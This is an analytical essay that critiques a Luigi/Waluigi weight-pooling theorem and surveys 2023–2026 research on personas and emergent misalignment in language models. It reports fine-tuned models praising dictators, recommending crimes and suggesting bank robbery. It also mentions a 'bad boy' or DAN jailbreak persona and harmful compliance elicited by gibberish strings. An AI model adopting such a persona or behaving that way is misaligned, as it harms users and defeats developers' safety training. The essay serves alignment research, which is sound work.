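A profile is positive for outcomes that the component favours and negative for those it disfavours. To compare two profiles, we multiply them outcome by outcome and average the results under P, which gives their inner product ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩. Lee and colleagues call a component aligned with Luigi if its inner product with Luigi's profile, *v*_H, is zero or more, and anti-aligned if the inner product is negative. The length ‖*v*_H‖ is the square root of ⟨*v*_H, *v*_H⟩ and measures how strong Luigi's preferences are.

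Now raise Luigi's weight by δ and change the other weights so that they still add up to one. The theorem requires the new pool P′ to stay close to the old one, which means that log(P′/P) has a length of at most ε. The result is then

Σ (rise in *w*ᵢ) · |⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*_H⟩| ≥ δ‖*v*_H‖² − (ε + ‖*r*‖)‖*v*_H‖ − Σ (fall in *w*ⱼ) · ⟨*v*ⱼ, *v*_H⟩

The first sum covers the anti-aligned components whose weights rise, and the last sum covers the aligned ones whose weights fall.

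| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σ (rise in *w*ᵢ) · \|⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*_H⟩\| | How much the opposed components gain, counting strong opponents of Luigi more heavily |
| δ‖*v*_H‖² | The push towards Luigi's preferences from raising his weight |
| (ε + ‖*r*‖)‖*v*_H‖ | The movement that the closeness condition allows, plus *r*, the error from treating the change as a straight line |
| Σ (fall in *w*ⱼ) · ⟨*v*ⱼ, *v*_H⟩ | The part of the push that disappears because other aligned components lose weight |

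The idea is like keeping a pair of scales nearly level. If we add something to one pan, we have to take something else off it or add something to the other. In the proof, the change in log-probabilities is a sum of the weight changes times the profiles, and the closeness condition limits how far that sum can move in Luigi's direction.

### A case with three outcomes

Suppose a reply can be kind, bland or hostile. Luigi gives these outcomes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, Waluigi gives them 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a neutral component gives each 1/3. If the starting weights are 0.2 for Luigi, 0.2 for Waluigi and 0.6 for the neutral component, Luigi and Waluigi cancel out, and the pool gives each outcome 1/3. Luigi's profile is (0.69, 0, −0.69), with length 0.566, and Waluigi's profile is the negative of Luigi's.

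We raise Luigi's weight by 0.1 and allow a change of at most ε = 0.03. The neutral component's profile is zero, so its loss of weight adds nothing to the last sum. If we ignore the small error *r*, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.1 − 0.03/0.566 = 0.047.

| Update | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Size of the change | Hostile replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 33.3% |
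| Waluigi stays the same | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.057, too large | 31.1% |
| Waluigi rises by the minimum | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.453 | 0.030 | 32.1% |
| Waluigi rises as much as Luigi | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 33.3% |

Waluigi's weight rises in the last two updates, but hostile replies don't become more likely than they were at the start. The theorem is about the weights inside the pool. Connecting it to Nardo's claim about how easy it is to get the opposite behaviour out of a model would take a further argument about how a prompt changes the weights.

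We also can't tell from the output whether Waluigi's weight rose. Weights of 0.253 for Luigi, 0.2 for Waluigi and 0.547 for the neutral component produce the same probabilities as the third row, and in that description Waluigi's weight didn't change. Lee and colleagues prove more generally, in their Theorem 11, that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a log-pool of any number of different components. In the forum discussion, Nardo had raised a similar worry about characters.

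### A special case that cannot occur

Lee and colleagues add a simpler version of the result, in which Waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and no aligned component loses weight. They conclude that if the pool stays close enough to the original, Waluigi's weight must rise.

These conditions contradict each other. The weights add up to one, so if Luigi's weight rises by δ and no other aligned component loses weight, Waluigi's weight must fall by at least δ. Both changes push the pool towards Luigi's preferences, so the pool can't stay as close to the original as this version requires. The statement is only vacuously true, because no update meets its conditions.

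The general inequality doesn't have this problem, and the three-outcome case shows how to fix the simpler version. A neutral component has to supply the weight that both Luigi and Waluigi gain. The special case rules this out because the paper's definition counts a neutral component as aligned.

The general inequality also allows another way to keep the pool close to the original. The example could include a milder friendly component, with a profile half as strong as Luigi's and the starting weights adjusted so that each outcome still has a probability of 1/3. Moving 0.1 of weight from this component to Luigi would then change the pool by only about 0.028, which is within the limit, without changing Waluigi's weight. Lee and colleagues write that efforts to strengthen Luigi while staying close to the original must be offset by more weight on an opposed component, but the last term of the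 inequality allows for this alternative.

### From the pool to a trained model

The theorem also makes assumptions about training, including that fine-tuning changes only the components' weights and not the components themselves. But fine-tuning adjusts a network's parameters, which could change the components too. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues keep the weights fixed and change the components to prove that a small change preserves a composition that benefits every component. An update of that kind could make a model friendlier without raising Waluigi's weight.

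Another assumption is that the model stays close to where it started. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this reasonable, but how close the model stays depends on the strength of the penalty. Allowing a larger change gives Luigi more room to grow without any compensation. In the three-outcome case, raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.06 would be enough to allow this.

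Lee and colleagues use their theory to support a method they call Waluigi shattering, in which developers first bring out the hostile component and then suppress it. They argue that this can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Their proof treats each component's profile as a direction in which training can move the model, and more directions allow a larger reduction for the same total change. For example, if the existing directions allow a reduction of 0.3 per unit of change and a new, perpendicular one allows 0.4, together they allow √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

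That calculation is correct, but it doesn't depend on the new direction being hostile. A profile and its exact opposite lie on the same line, so adding a friendly component with the opposite profile would give the same reduction. The comparison also starts from the same model in both cases, so it leaves out any harm done while training the model to be hostile.

Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and say that readers should take "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as "heuristic names for directions or components" in the mathematical model. They don't claim to have found such components inside a network. To test the theory on a trained model, researchers would first need a way to identify the model's components without relying on the theory. They could then measure the weights before and after fine-tuning.

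## Persona experiments, 2023 to 2026: who cites the essays and who does not

Outside this theoretical work, researchers have been looking for characters in trained models since 2023. Some ask a model to answer questionnaires in different roles. Others search the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, for a pattern that corresponds to a character.

Two early studies show these approaches. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi and colleagues asked how a model trained on unlabeled text can tell true statements from false ones. They proposed that truthful writers have other features in common, so a model can learn a "truthful persona" that covers many topics. Before the model answered, they could predict from its activations whether the answer would be true, and fine-tuning on one set of facts made the model more truthful on new topics. In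 *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač and colleagues used psychological questionnaires and found that a model's stated values changed with the context, even when the context didn't obviously call for different values. Their title shares the word "superposition" with Nardo's essay, but that doesn't show where they got it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming case of narrow training with broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and none of the answers mentioned the security holes. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They saw it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but only 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions,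 as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

In a control experiment, the training requests explained that the code was for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly the same. The main difference, and so a clue to the cause, was what the answers implied about the person writing them. Somebody who hides security holes in a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike a teacher who supplies them on request.

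*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect isn't limited to code. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank.

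Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for inaccurate answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy persona" or mentioned the jailbreak persona DAN.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, so researchers can "steer" a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction while the model generates text.

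Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of the ten stood out, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

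The team chose these features for their effect on misalignment, so the steering results alone don't show that the feature represents a character. The text that activates it is better evidence, because the team didn't use that text to select the features. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that, in ordinary training text, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that fine-tuning used something the model had already learned about villains.

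Training on just 200 harmless examples also completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This result does not support Nardo's conjecture that a model gets stuck in its bad characters, though that conjecture was about conversations, not training.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a general account of such results. In pre-training, which produces a base model, the model learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

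On this account, a training example is evidence about the Assistant. Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is an honest helper, 1% that it is a saboteur and 1% that it is careless. Without being asked, the helper would write insecure code 1% of the time, the saboteur 50% and the careless one 20%. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the saboteur's probability to 30%, and a second raises it to 83%. If the user had requested insecure code, all three might have supplied it equally often, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. This would explain why Betley's security-course version was mostly harmless. Developers now use the same idea in inoculation prompting, where they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour is no longer evidence that the Assistant has a bad character.

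Marks and colleagues write, "We claim no originality for the ideas presented here," and list six earlier works as sources, including "janus, 2022". They cite Janus again, together with Jacob Andreas, when they say that a model must learn "an agent model or persona" to predict text well. Janus posted two of the three essays in 2022, but both citations are about simulated characters, so they almost certainly refer to *Simulators*.

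These citations credit Janus for the framing but don't support the post's claims. The post makes the second point with its own example, in which a base model continues a story about a man who betrays a colleague, and it draws its evidence from experiments that came after the essay. It still owes much of its framing to Janus. For example, it discusses a view in which the model is like an engine that no more controls the Assistant "than the laws of physics puppet humans", a comparison Janus also makes.

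The account also predicts that stories about AI systems will influence the Assistant, because the Assistant is an AI. Shanahan and Singler supported a similar idea with two conversations. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues have since run a controlled comparison. They added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text, and the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse.

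It is less clear whether such an influence lasts. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and the questions and answers only 0.19 million.

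### Has the model changed character or lost its range?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training changes which character a model plays by default and also damages the other characters it can play. If only the default changed, the others should still be available to anyone who asks for them.

They took four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, and fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Every copy played each of 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. Costa and Vicente later gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

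| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale, morality | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale, personality | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o's character and question pairs with repeated answers at least four points apart, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |
| Average loss of consistency, four models | – | 60% | 75% |

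The characters became cruder and less consistent. But most of the loss in consistency also occurred after training on secure code, so only a small part of it is specific to harmful data. The shift towards extreme answers is better evidence of an effect specific to harmful data, because secure code didn't cause it at all on the personality questionnaire.

General incompetence doesn't explain these results. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format.

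It is harder to rule out that the new default character is bad at playing other characters. If fine-tuning had turned the Assistant into a sarcastic troll, for example, the troll might play a churchgoer as a caricature. The lookup task doesn't test for this. Costa and Vicente also looked at the activations of one Qwen model in 1,000 roles. The activations varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and the difference was mostly in the network's last layers. This could mean that the model's ability to represent characters was damaged, but a default character that caricatures its roles could produce the same result. The result also comes from only one training run of each kind.

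This "collapse" is quite different from Janus's mode collapse, because these models became less likely to repeat an answer.

### A persona that was there before the training

Nadaf describes two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the inference account, the model uses its training data as evidence to update its estimate of who is writing. On the accumulation account, training changes parts of the network that also affect unrelated behaviour, and the breadth of the misalignment is a by-product.

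Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised this difference with four directions out of a possible 5,120. The sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

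Nadaf then removed the shared directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and separately added them to a model without that fine-tuning.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

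This is strong evidence that the directions matter for the misalignment. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, or perhaps any character. When a model was already misaligned, removing the directions eliminated only about a third of its misaligned behaviour.

The inference account did less well in a more direct test. It predicts that insecure code will cause more misalignment than the same code presented as educational. Nadaf found this difference in the first step of training, but not in the finished models' answers. After insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. This model's behaviour therefore didn't reproduce the result of Betley's control, which is the best reason to think that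 models respond to the author's apparent intentions.

Nadaf studied a model that already had assistant training, so the directions could have come from that training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes an earlier origin more likely. The study found usable directions for four traits after only 0.22% of Olmo 3's pre-training, and most of them could still steer the finished assistant. However, a direction found that early may represent little more than the trait's vocabulary, and the directions continued to develop afterwards.

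*Whether, Not Which* (2026) presents a similar finding about emotions as support for the persona selection model. Simple classifiers detected emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned models. This shows that the information was there before assistant training, but not that the model organises it by character.

### The same data with a different training method

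Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the same training data can point to different characters depending on how a developer trains the model. If training data are evidence about a character, they should point to the same one regardless of the training method.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code using either full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. LoRA's "rank" limits how complicated the change to the model can be. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In a series of LoRA runs, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

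Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a shortcut. A low-rank LoRA run has little room to learn a new skill, so it uses a bad persona the model already has, while full fine-tuning has room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. This goes beyond the persona selection model, in which the result depends on the kind of person who would write such an answer. The explanation isn't a general law, since full fine-tuning on insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of Qwen's answers misaligned.

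Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad advice produce the same villainous persona. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that they had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt used the same three datasets but found similarities between 0.04 and 0.12, after rescaling the activations to discount directions in which all of them vary a lot. Without that rescaling, the similarity between the financial and sports personas was 0.57 instead of 0.04. The studies also differ in model size and training method, so it is too early to conclude that there is a single evil persona.

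### Whom the experiments credit

Few of these papers trace the idea of learned characters back to *Simulators*, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does. It says researchers have "hypothesized that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas in the corpus" and cites Janus, Marks and colleagues, and Chalmers. It then argues from this hypothesis that an assistant may inherit unintended values, which is a reason to intervene during pre-training. The reference to Janus is therefore a premise citation, although the other two sources would support the premise without it.

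*Where is the Mind?* (2026) says that the insight that models adopt roles "was developed through the simulator framework" and that experiments have strengthened it since. The paper differs from the framework on whether characters persist. In the simulator picture, characters come and go with the text, while persona research suggests that some are stable enough to help distinguish one mind in a model from another.

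*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) is about making a persona hard to bring out even when a user asks for it. The table shows the source of each work's starting point.

| Work | Whom it credits for the idea of learned characters or personas | Use of *Simulators* there |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Andreas, Janus, Shanahan and others | Framing |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Janus, Marks, Chalmers | Premise |
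| *Where is the Mind?* | The "simulator framework", then Marks | Framing, by name |
| *LLM Persona Unlearning* | Shanahan, Tseng, Marks | None |
| Costa and Vicente | Marks | None |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Wang, Chen, Soligo and their colleagues | None |

Nadaf cites none of the three essays. The reference list does include Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models*, a 2022 conference paper that Marks and colleagues credit alongside Janus.

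The persona selection model has become the usual reference for an idea its authors say isn't theirs. Citing it instead of *Simulators* gives readers a survey of experiments, which the essay couldn't provide. Like the essay, though, it isn't peer-reviewed. It is a post on a company's research blog, with a copy on LessWrong titled *the persona selection model*.

### What would count against simulated characters?

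Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence for simulated characters than it may seem, because a model with a general sense of good and bad, and no characters, might also behave badly in general after learning to behave badly at one thing. Results in which the traits have no moral connection are more useful. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviors fit a 19th-century writer, and a general sense of good and bad would not explain why they appear together.

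Marks and colleagues also say that behaviour very different from that of any person or fictional character in the training text would count as evidence against their account. Models do sometimes behave strangely, for example by claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or by complying with harmful requests when given strings of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a model trying and failing to portray the Assistant, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. This is a reasonable explanation of arithmetic mistakes, but if it can be applied to any strange output, the account can't be refuted by such outputs. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which errors a poor portrayal should produce.

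A coin-flip test comes closer to a decisive result. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the beginning of a user's message instead of replying to it. In the message, the user was going to flip a coin to choose between setting a harmless probability problem and asking for help with a mass poisoning. In one version, heads led to the harmless problem, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. This preference appeared across 50 variants. The base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

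A neutral simulator has no reason to favour one side of a user's coin, and although the Assistant does, it isn't the one writing. Either the Assistant's preferences have spread into the model's predictions about other people, or the model treats the whole text as something the Assistant might be making up. The first possibility would count against the clean separation of simulator and simulacrum in Janus's essay, at least for fine-tuned models. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by having the model predict coin flips in a text that clearly has another source, such as an old newspaper report, where the outcome still matters to the Assistant.

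### When steering away from a bad persona backfires

One result from 2026 looks like the Waluigi effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, which made 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they repeated the training while steering the model's activations away from the misaligned persona, the share rose to 49.7%.

Nadaf reports this as an increase from 24% to 51%, based on one training run per condition. The original has three runs per condition, and 51.2% is the highest result among them. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in all three runs. Steering away from a random direction gave between 15.5% and 19.4%, no higher than without steering, so the effect is specific to the persona direction.

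Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated for the steering. Suppose giving the bad medical answers requires a level of 2 along the persona direction. If the researchers subtract 4 at every step, the model has to learn a level of 6 to give the same answers. Once they stop subtracting, the model is at 6, three times as far towards the bad persona as ordinary training would have taken it. Chen and colleagues had used the same logic in reverse, adding the bad direction during training so that the model didn't need to learn it.

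This is good evidence that the persona plays a part in how the model learns to give bad advice. It doesn't show that training for a good trait strengthens the opposite one, because every training example was harmful. Training pushed the model toward bad answers, and the steering increased how much the model had to change to give them. A test of Nardo's claim would need training examples that reward good behaviour.

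Drake and Eberstadt warn that "remove the direction" isn't a general recipe, and suggest that removal may be counterproductive for openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. Their experiment doesn't show that removing a bad persona is dangerous, however, because they steered the activations in the opposite direction, which the model can still counteract. Nadaf removed the persona directions during training on bad advice, which left the model nothing to counteract, and misalignment fell to zero. The two experiments used models of different sizes and different training methods, so a direct comparison would have to run both interventions on the same model. It should also include larger models, since the steering result comes from one with only seven billion parameters.

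### Is the opposite easier to bring out after training?

Nardo's central claim is that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. None of these experiments was designed to test this, but some compare models with more and less training in good behaviour. If Nardo is right, the models with more of this training should become misaligned more readily.

| Models and harmful training | Less training in good behaviour | More training in good behaviour |
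|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on wrong answers | High misalignment without safety training | About the same |
| o3-mini, rewarded for wrong answers | Substantially more misalignment without safety training | Less |
| Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA on insecure code | Base model: 1.8% | Instruction-tuned: 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Base model: 21.3% | Instruction-tuned: 22.1% |

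The two OpenAI comparisons come from Wang and colleagues, and the o3-mini result is the opposite of what Nardo's claim predicts. The comparisons are imperfect because the versions without safety training had still learned to be helpful assistants, and the o3-mini version still refused some requests.

Drake and Eberstadt made the Qwen comparisons. Only the LoRA result supports Nardo's view, and the support is weak. Drake and Eberstadt also trained on secure code and subtracted the resulting misalignment rate, leaving an increase of 1.4 percentage points for the base model and 3.3 for the instruction-tuned one. The uncertainty ranges, 0.5 to 2.8 and 0.8 to 6.3, overlap substantially.

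Adding the bad persona directly to the activations didn't settle the question either. In one test, it mostly made the base model incoherent, which would mean that instruction training makes the persona easier to express. In a later test with adjusted strengths, the base model expressed the persona and the instruction-tuned models resisted it.

All these comparisons elicit bad behaviour through further training or steering, whereas Nardo was mainly concerned with what users can bring out by prompting. *LLM Persona Unlearning* defines a suitable measure for that. A prompt asks for a persona *p* and describes a situation, the model answers many times, and a scorer rates how strongly each answer displays *p*. The average is

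E_p(θ; c, x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, c for the request and x for the situation. The paper points out that this score may be low when the model plays its usual assistant and still be high when somebody asks for the persona. That would be enough for the LessWrong wiki's looser definition of the Waluigi effect.

To test Nardo's stricter definition, researchers could train a model to be honest and measure its score for a dishonest persona before and after, using the same requests and situations. An increase would not be enough, because a base model is bad at following requests, and learning to follow them could raise the score for every persona. Researchers would therefore also need to train a second copy of the model to follow instructions, using examples unrelated to honesty. If the honest copy then played a liar better than the second copy did, but played a coward or a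 pessimist no better, honesty training would have made dishonesty easier to bring out.
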